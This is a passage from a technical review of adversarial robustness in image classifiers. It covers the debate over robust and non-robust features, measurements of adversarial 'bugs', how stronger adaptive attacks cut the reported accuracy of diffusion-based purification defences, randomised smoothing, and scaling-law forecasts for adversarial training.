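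The result with random labels is weaker evidence. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the paper in the online journal Distill, points out that an attack can also push robust features slightly towards the new label. The push is too small to change what a person sees, but it is the same in every picture with that label, so a network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled pictures and 6.8% on those labelled by the fixed rule. The fixed rule avoids the problem because the robust features still strongly indicate the original class.

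Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset with the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones whose ordinarily trained versions were fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

### What this predicts about the gap

If this account is right, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it discards signals that are correct on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues worked out how this happens for two classes whose features are normally distributed. Feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and variance σᵢ² in both. The most accurate classifier gives it the weight μᵢ/σᵢ². In a slightly simplified version of the problem, with a small ℓ2 budget, they proved that adversarial training learns the same means but replaces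 each variance σ² with

½σ² + 1/λ + √( σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴ )

where 1/λ increases with the budget. The formula raises small variances by a much larger factor than large ones, so the features with small variances lose most of their weight.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. The resulting classifier is 92% accurate on unaltered inputs but only about 50% accurate against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. Adversarial training with 1/λ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.73, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs to 86% and raises accuracy under the same attack to 79%.

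The remaining gap in this example is 7 points. A robustly useful feature only has to keep some of its correlation with the class under attack, so a network that uses only such features can still lose accuracy. The account therefore explains why undefended networks have a very large gap and why defending them lowers clean accuracy, but it doesn't predict how large a defended network's gap should be.

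This explanation fits the finding that robust training needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network that has to ignore some useful features gets less information from each picture. They don't claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They give an example with two features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training also uses the fragile feature and so doesn't find that classifier.

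### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. He trained ten more copies of the attacked network f from different random starting points. To turn a picture of class y into one that f assigns to class t, he minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term makes f answer incorrectly, and the second keeps the copies f₁, …, f₁₀ correct. A change that adds target-class features all the networks have learned raises the second term, so the attack has to use weaknesses specific to f.

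With changes of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, nearly as many as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples made a newly trained network give the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, a network trained on his examples learned the visible shapes and little else. It gave the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary test pictures and the correct label to 2.5%.

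His results with ordinary PGD were also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues. At 8/255, the new network labelled 23.7% of test pictures correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label. The network still learned something about ordinary pictures from the attack's changes, but whether a network learns more from them than from visible shapes evidently depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures. It was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The vulnerability came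 from fitting the wrong labels, as the law of Bubeck and Sellke would suggest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to comments on their original paper in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They wrote that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, only to claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because attacks can also use features that help with classification. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the examples that didn't fool it.

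This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the stronger reading of the paper's title. If both kinds of example are common, a network with only robust features could still be easy to attack.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), another comment on what the experiments measure, showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures by training on unaltered pictures that are all mislabelled. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the comparison and argued that an error can teach a new network about real pictures only if it reflects a feature that is useful on real pictures. For example, if a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, its error still carries the information that frogs often appear on green backgrounds.

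Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad, because every dataset has some. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all real pictures but changes sharply on pictures very close to them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, raised by Goh in another comment, that adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled pictures would then fail on real ones. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than that features meeting the definition exist.

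### Other ways of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides classification with labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the method of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels; contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly; masked-image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture; and diffusion. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation.

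Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the one that the same method reached with ordinary pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, like the meaningless patterns that an attacker can plant in training data to control a classifier.

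The comparison with planted patterns is limited because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs, while the networks in the relabelling experiment classified ordinary photographs correctly. A shortcut that works only for classification still raises a classifier's clean accuracy, and adversarial training would still have to remove it. The result is better evidence of what these features are than of how much they add to the gap.

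Li and colleagues also found that ordinary training on "robust" versions of CIFAR-10 gave 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 in one test and 3.5% in another, and that contrastive learning gave 0.2%. They took this as evidence that the data are not the only source of the vulnerability.

### Measuring the mix

By 2026 it was fairly clear that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often attacks produce each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their predicted probabilities. Such copies tend to learn very similar decision boundaries, so a change that adds or removes features of the data should affect them too. If their average prediction barely changes, the attack has probably exploited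 a flaw specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

To compare the copies' average prediction on the original picture, p, with the one on the attacked picture, q, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance. With m as the average of p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

They divide this by the average distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the copies, and a score of 1 means it changed their output as much as replacing the picture with one of the other class would.

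For example, suppose that with two classes, the copies typically assign the right class a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers the probability of the original class from 90% to 83%, the score is about 0.10. If the attack lowers that probability to 60%, the score is about 0.36, although the copies still give the right answer. Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so even their loosest threshold for a bug is strict.

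They tested the idea in two ways. First, they trained classifiers on relabelled examples built by Nakkiran's method. Accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. Second, they took pictures already attacked with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts. Ordinary targeted examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original picture's label.

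This may help explain why simple input transformations worked so well in early tests. They can undo an attack that depends on a small region of misclassified inputs, but not one that has changed features the classifier needs. However, the attacker in this test, unlike an adaptive one, did not prepare for the random changes.

The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 networks under targeted PGD with 100 steps. The first number in each cell is robust accuracy, and the second is the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

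| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% / 64.3% | 3.7% / 39.6% | 0.7% / 14.5% | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79.1% / 27.8% | 7.5% / 16.2% | 0.7% / 3.8% | 0.6% / 0.2% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | – | 42.2% / 40.3% | 9.3% / 30.9% | 2.0% / 9.6% |
| Adversarial | – | – | 78.8% / 42.8% | 61.6% / 36.6% |

Against the ordinary network, most successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs by this measure, and almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, and that gradient attacks mostly use features once the budget allows it. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every picture. PGD rarely found them because nothing in its objective steers it away from features.

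The adversarially trained network needed much larger changes before features dominated to the same extent. The share of bugs was 24.5% at 16/255 and fell to 3.5% at 32/255. At 8/255, the network's clean accuracy was 87.8% and the gap was 26.2 points. If the 36.6% share of bugs applies to the whole gap, bugs account for about 10 points of it. The estimate is rough because an attack aimed at a single target class is weaker than AutoAttack, and some of the other examples may have affected the copies only moderately. On SVHN, the share of bugs at the same budget was only 9.4%.

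### Sharpness and the "robust" dataset

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's parameters instead of the picture:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change a little. Earlier researchers had noticed that SAM makes networks slightly more robust without lowering clean accuracy, and had suggested that it leads them to learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that the gain came from having fewer bugs instead. At 1/255, SAM cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. They then measured how large a change was needed to fool a network when the attack followed the gradients of the retrained copies, which steers it towards shared features. The average was 0.013 per colour value, or about 3 steps out of 255, with both ordinary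 training and SAM. With adversarial training it was 0.051, or 13 steps.

SAM therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before. This fits with what they also observed, that the loss has a sharp minimum around a bug, while around an example that uses features it is about as flat as around an ordinary picture. It also explains why SAM gives no useful protection at 8/255, where an attacker can change the features directly.

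Crawford and colleagues also retested the "robust" dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. In their replication, ordinary training on it gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original pictures. This test was much harder than the original, because 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, about seven times the budget of 0.25 at which Ilyas and colleagues had found 48% accuracy. At 3/255, the dataset raised robust accuracy to 42.2%, from 3.7% with ordinary pictures.

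Only 9.6% of the remaining successful attacks scored below 0.10 at 8/255, so most also affected the retrained copies. If the dataset had removed the non-robust features, most of these attacks should have been bugs. Crawford and colleagues therefore concluded that the network had learned non-robust features again. To check, they built another dataset from this network's last layer. Its pictures looked like the random starting pictures, not the pictures whose labels they carried, as also happens when the source is an ordinary network.

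Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones. A robust feature for wheels, for instance, might combine many faint edge patterns, each of which is easy to reverse. Pictures that contain the whole combination also contain these patterns, so a network trained in the ordinary way can learn to rely on only a few of them. On this view, Li and colleagues' low scores show that a developer can't force a network to use robust features just by choosing its training pictures, not that robust features leave a further weakness open.

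The measure can't fully settle this. It detects weaknesses that retrained copies share, but copies trained on the same altered pictures may share weaknesses for other reasons. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes the relabelling result to interference between useful features that overlap inside the network.

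## 2022 onwards: cleaning inputs with generative models

Many attacks add faint patterns to a picture to make a classifier choose the wrong class. A developer can try to remove these patterns before the picture reaches the classifier, instead of training the classifier to ignore them. Early attempts with generative models, such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, did much worse under adaptive attacks than their developers had claimed. By 2022, developers could use diffusion models, a better kind of generative model.

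The generative model used for cleaning was the diffusion model, which Rebuffi and colleagues had already used to generate training pictures. To train one, the developer adds random noise of varying strength to ordinary pictures and trains a network to predict that noise. The network's prediction also gives an estimate of the score, which is the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy picture more probable.

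### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence called DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Add noise to the incoming picture x: x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is standard normal noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t rises from 0 to 1.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t back to 0. Each small step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
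3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network needs to train on attacked pictures. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t to 0.1, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. Diffusion models normally scale colour values to between −1 and 1, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the attacker can shift each value by at most about 0.06.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of ordinary and attacked pictures become more alike as the noise increases. The theorem doesn't quantify how alike they are at t = 0.1, though, and the linearity argument suggests that much of the attack remains. Together, the attacker's 3,072 small shifts can move the picture by about 3.3 in a single direction, or ten standard deviations of the noise. The reverse process therefore has to remove much of the attack.

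### How much noise to add

With too little noise, the attack survives, and with too much, the object disappears. A second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. At t = 0 the purified picture is simply the attacked one, at a distance of ‖δ‖₂. The bound only gets looser as t rises, so it describes the harm that noise does but not the benefit.

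In experiments by Nie and colleagues, raising t steadily lowered clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, raising t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and increased accuracy under a fairly weak attack from 77.4% to 81.4%.

With a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, measured on 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design in the comparison scored 65.24% under the same attack. DiffPure also seemed to withstand very different attacks. With a ResNet-50, it scored 70.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 55.0% against attacks that slightly warp the image, while a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 19.2% and 4.8%.

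When Nie and colleagues used a version of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.9%. They argued that this deterministic version was easier to attack because it was less random. If so, much of the 70.64% depended on randomness, which should have raised doubts about that figure, because randomness can either protect a classifier or just make the test less reliable.

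### Why the defence was hard to test

An attacker with full knowledge of DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step. The standard way to compute it stores the intermediate results of all the steps, so a purifier with 100 steps needs roughly 100 times as much memory as one with a single step. Researchers have used four ways around this:

- *The identity approximation* skips the purifier when computing the gradient, as in the earlier attacks on JPEG compression. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that diffusion purifiers change even unattacked pictures a lot, so the approximation is poor.
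- *The adjoint method* solves a second equation that carries the gradient back through the process. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurate the numerical solver is. Nie and colleagues used this method.
- *The surrogate process* computes gradients through a purifier with fewer, longer steps.
- *Checkpointing* saves only the picture and the noise at each step, then recomputes each step when the gradient passes back through it. This gives exact gradients for about twice the computation.

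Because the purifier's outputs are random, the attacker usually averages the gradient over 20 purifications at each step, which makes the attack slower. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, needed 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 picture with checkpointing. Most tests therefore use about 500 pictures instead of 10,000, which leaves a sampling error of about four percentage points in either direction.

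### From 70.64% to 42.75%

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure on 512 images with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 purifications. Accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used gradients from the surrogate process. The defence was the same in both tests, so the 27.5-point difference came from the quality of the gradients.

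Plain PGD was a stronger attack here than AutoAttack, the usual standard, which left accuracy at 63.60% even with the better gradients. Lee and Kim also tested a purifier that guides the reverse process with the input image. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under the identity approximation to 24.06% under theirs. A stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024) gave a similar estimate for DiffPure, 45.83%.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in existing checkpointing programs. In some, rounding probably made the backward pass run the score network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Some did not reproduce the same random noise in both passes, which matters for guided purifiers. None included the extra path by which the input image influences a guided purifier.

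Kassis and colleagues also disputed the idea that a purifier must return an ordinary picture of the right class. The score network is itself a neural network, so an attacker can choose inputs that cause it to make errors. The attacked picture changes what the network computes at every step, so the reverse process can end at a picture of the wrong class. They describe this as changing the network's parameters, but the weights stay fixed.

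Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures. They used AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. Without purification, the classifier was right on 95.10% of these pictures. The first number in each cell is for one purification per picture, and the second is for averaging the logits from 50 purifications.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 | Robustness gap |
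|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based diffusion (DiffPure) | 89.00% / 93.33% | 45.69% / 42.75% | 43.3 / 50.6 points |
| Discrete diffusion | 85.69% / 92.94% | 40.20% / 35.29% | 45.5 / 57.7 points |
| Energy-based | 72.16% / 85.69% | 7.84% / 6.08% | 64.3 / 79.6 points |

The difference between Lee and Kim's 46.84% and the 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients is within the sampling error, since the pictures were different. But Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack on their own 510 pictures, and accuracy was 50.59%, about eight points higher than with exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from DiffPure's published 40.93% to 22%, though the 22% was measured on only 100 pictures.

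The energy-based purifier uses a network that assigns each picture a number called its energy, which is low for ordinary pictures. It changes the input in 1,500 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Hill, who co-wrote the MEFA paper, had helped to develop this defence in 2021, when it scored 54.9% under the identity approximation.

To attack the defence with exact gradients, the attacker needs to know how the downhill direction changes as the picture changes, which is a second derivative of the energy. The original network was built from straight-line pieces, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so its exact gradient is no more useful than the identity approximation. Du and colleagues trained a similar network with smooth units, which scored 49.80% under the identity approximation and 6.08% under exact gradients. The 6.08% is for the smooth network,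 but it suggests that the original network's 54.9% is another case of obfuscated gradients.

### One purification, fifty, or the worst of ten

With a random purifier, a classifier can label the same attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it is wrong in 30% of runs. An evaluator who runs it once will count the picture as robust 70% of the time. If the evaluator runs it ten times and counts any mistake as a success for the attacker, the picture counts as robust only 3% of the time. If the system takes a majority vote over 51 runs, the picture counts as robust more than 99% of the time.

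Averaging over many purification runs strengthens whichever answer is more common for a picture. In tests by Du and colleagues, averaging over 50 runs raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255, apparently because most of the pictures whose predicted class varied between runs were classified wrongly more often than correctly. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, most such pictures were classified correctly more often than wrongly, and accuracy under attack rose from 70.00% to 77.65%.

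Averaging also makes the result steadier. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 pictures. With one purification, DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%, and with 50 it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. Even the steadier figures are well above the roughly 42% they found on 510 pictures, so 60 pictures are too few for a reliable estimate.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing a single purification understates the danger, because an attacker can submit the same picture again. Kassis and colleagues agreed. When they corrected the gradients and counted a picture as robust only if all of several purifications gave the right answer, accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42.75% reported by Du and colleagues, who used a different rule for success.

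By contrast, Du and colleagues warned that stopping at the first failed purification can make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under its attack. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and re-tested the attacked images, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50.

Which rule makes sense depends on the system. For a spam filter that allows unlimited retries, the worst of many runs is the appropriate measure. Averaging 50 purifications before answering makes retrying less useful to an attacker, but takes 50 times the computation per image. Kassis and colleagues recommended a majority vote and found that it helped to some extent against norm-bounded attacks. They then adapted a watermark-removal method, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, and report that it reduced accuracy to about 0%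 even with voting. They distinguish these changes from norm-bounded ones, so the result isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255.

New purifiers in 2026 were still tested with attacks of very different strength. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% over three norms under the identity approximation, but in tests by Du and colleagues that approximation left DiffPure's accuracy above 80%. *NADD* (2026) calls the surrogate process the most precise approximation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 purifications per step. *TARO* (2026) warns that when a purifier runs its own optimisation, common software discards by default the second derivatives an attacker needs, so the test only appears to be a full white-box attack.

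### What protection remains

Even with exact gradients, DiffPure kept 42.75% accuracy, whereas an undefended network would have close to none. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the originals. After an attack at 8/255, CIFAR-10 pictures were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and after purification they were 3.64 away. Purified pictures also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity, so the protection does not come from restoring the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purifiers tend to smooth or redirect an attacker's changes and rarely reverse them.

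Most of that distance comes from the purifier's own noise. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same picture with different random noise, the changes had a correlation of only 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and altered the picture slightly, the correlation rose to 0.93. Purification shrank a cloud of altered pictures from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24 with fixed noise, but expanded it to 3.28 when the noise varied.

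Yuezhang and Wei then let the attacker use the exact noise the purifier would use in the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% when PGD averaged over many draws of the noise, but 23.7% when the noise was fixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. They regard the lower figures as the true robustness and attribute the higher ones to gradient masking. They argue that averaging does not remove the masking, because the attack it produces has a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on a particular draw.

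The 23.7% accuracy with fixed noise is probably too pessimistic for a purifier whose noise stays unpredictable. An attacker who knows the noise can make a different change for every draw, while a real attacker usually has to choose one change before the purifier picks its noise. The real attacker can't do better, and may do worse, so some of the difference between 59.3% and 23.7% may be real protection. If the attacker can learn or control the random seed, 23.7% is the relevant number.

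The protection that survives fixed noise comes from the shrinking. Yuezhang and Wei measured it with a compression rate. For a purifier f with fixed noise and a small change η,

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

The table shows how the rate and robust accuracy changed with the number of noise steps on CIFAR-10. One hundred steps correspond to t = 0.1 in DiffPure.

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack, fixed noise |
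|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At a compression rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 shrinks to roughly 1.8/255 by the time it reaches the classifier. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues tested scored 66.5% at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255, so an accuracy of 23.7% is about what one would expect. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a change the classifier alone could withstand on each picture, then used the compression rate to predict the accuracy of the whole system. They predicted 26.0% for the purifier in the table at 100 steps. For a deterministic purifier, the predicted accuracy was 10.6% and the measured accuracy was 10.9%. For a purifier that skips the initial noise, the prediction was 40.9% and the measured accuracy was 34.9%.

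The shrinking happens because the reverse process pulls pictures towards more probable ones. In a simple case where pictures follow a normal distribution, a step of size h multiplies a change in a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.005, one step halves a change in a direction with variance 0.01, but removes only half a percent of it when the variance is 1. The purifier thus leaves changes that resemble ordinary variation almost untouched and mainly removes those in directions where ordinary pictures hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are fragile in these low-variance directions. When Fawzi and colleagues restricted attacks to pictures a generator could produce, the changes had to be much larger than in unrestricted attacks.

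The classifier behind the purifier is as fragile as before, so a change large enough to survive purification still fools it. This would explain why DiffPure does better at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where Du and colleagues measured a gap of 17 points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker's ℓ2 change can be three and a half times as large. With a WideResNet-28-10 and 50 purifications, DiffPure loses only 1.8 points of clean accuracy but has a gap of about 51 points at 8/255. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially with generated images and got a gap of 25 points, but its clean accuracy was only 86%.

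### Realistic compression

The compression networks that Räber and colleagues tested also act as purifiers. They store a short code for each picture and rebuild the picture from the code. When the rebuilt pictures looked realistic, these networks were much harder to attack than JPEG.

This advantage could plausibly be real robustness. Yuezhang and Wei concluded that a good purifier should map all slightly altered versions of a picture to nearly the same output, and that the classifier should still classify that output correctly. A short code forces many inputs to share an output, and a realistic reconstruction resembles the pictures the classifier was trained on.

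The same paper also shows that an attack can easily fail for other reasons. Räber and colleagues first attacked a diffusion purifier using a separate image-to-image network. The attack failed, probably because the network did not capture how much the purifier's outputs vary. They then attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute the gradient through the whole defence. After 100 steps of PGD, which took two days on two A100 processors, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. Most of their attacks on compression were much shorter, so the advantage of realistic pictures probably comes partly from real protection and partly from weak testing.

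### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the argument over attacks by giving a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns any classifier into a vote. The system adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability p above one half under the noise, no change with an ℓ2 size below

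R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

This distance is the same as in the earlier calculation for errors under noise, which assumed a flat boundary. A flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path is the worst case for the vote, because with any other shape and the same p, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far.

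Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with an R of at least r. It can only fall as r grows, because each picture has its own R and stops counting once r exceeds it. A developer can try to raise R by using more noise, but more noise also hides the object, which lowers p and makes the vote wrong more often. The number of copies also limits R. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.993%, so R is at most 3.8σ.

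Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so p is often low. Cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it helps. The proof still holds because it applies to whatever produces the answer for each copy, including a diffusion model and classifier together. Yuezhang and Wei cite work that obtained useful certified robustness this way.

DiffPure also begins by adding normal noise, so a vote over the classifier's answers on many purified copies would come with a guarantee against changes within a certain radius. At t = 0.1, σ is about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. A picture with p = 99% would have a radius of 0.39, and with 100,000 copies the radius could never exceed about 0.65. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value requires a radius of 1.74. Kassis and colleagues add that certification needs thousands of noisy copies per picture, and that an attacker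 can exceed the certified radius without people noticing the change.

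## 2024 onwards: scaling limits, invalid images and the gap today

By 2023, adversarial training on generated images had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 71%, and larger networks and more images were still bringing small gains. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out more than two hundred training runs to estimate how far this could go. They fitted a formula to some of the results and extrapolated it to networks and training sets far larger than anyone could afford.

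### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures each. They measured the quality of the picture generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is 0 when the two match exactly. The best generator had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.5.

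For a network with N parameters trained on D pictures, the fitted formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on test pictures, so it combines the ordinary loss with the change in the network's answers under attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of pictures grows. The third depends only on the quality of the pictures, and it never falls below 0.48. A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts the loss to accuracy under 40 steps of PGD:

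accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This accuracy tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that were not used to fit it. It showed that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had been trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million parameters.

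Their best network, the WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million generated pictures, some more than once. The pictures had an average FID of about 1.75, and the formula gives the network an accuracy of 73.5%. The table shows what the formula gives after then removing each limit in turn.

| Setting | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
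|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 as trained | 0.698 | 73.5% |
| Unlimited network size | 0.639 | 77.9% |
| Unlimited pictures of the same quality as well | 0.564 | 83.4% |
| Perfect generated pictures as well | 0.480 | 89.8% |

On these figures, most of the possible improvement comes from the number and quality of the training pictures. The classifier would still misclassify about 10% of the test pictures under attack, however many resources the developer used.

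### Why the plateau is out of reach

Progress towards 90% would be extremely slow because the exponents, 0.24 and 0.23, are small. Even if a developer divides computation well between network size and training images, using ten times as much removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Halving that part of the loss takes roughly 365 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect training images. That is around 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024, and about 700 million times the computation used for their own best network. With the rounded constants above, that much computation would raise accuracy to 88.7%.

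The evidence for slow improvement is stronger than the evidence for the exact height of the plateau. A second version of the formula, which treats low-quality pictures differently, has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same straight line converts to 86.8% accuracy. That line is an extrapolation, because the networks used to fit it scored in the seventies at best. It also can't hold over the whole range, because it would predict more than 100% accuracy at losses below 0.34. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the study as showing that robustness "plateaus near 90% accuracy", but no network has come close enough to that level for anyone to observe a plateau.

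The constants may also differ for other kinds of network, since Bartoldson and colleagues fitted only WideResNets, on one dataset and with one training method. They conclude that better algorithms and architectures would help more than size alone. The formula is best read as a forecast for the methods of 2024.

### Pictures that no longer show their class

If the formula predicts that some loss remains even with unlimited resources, either the formula is wrong or part of the test is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack had changed some pictures so much that they no longer showed their original class. No classifier should be expected to label these invalid images correctly.

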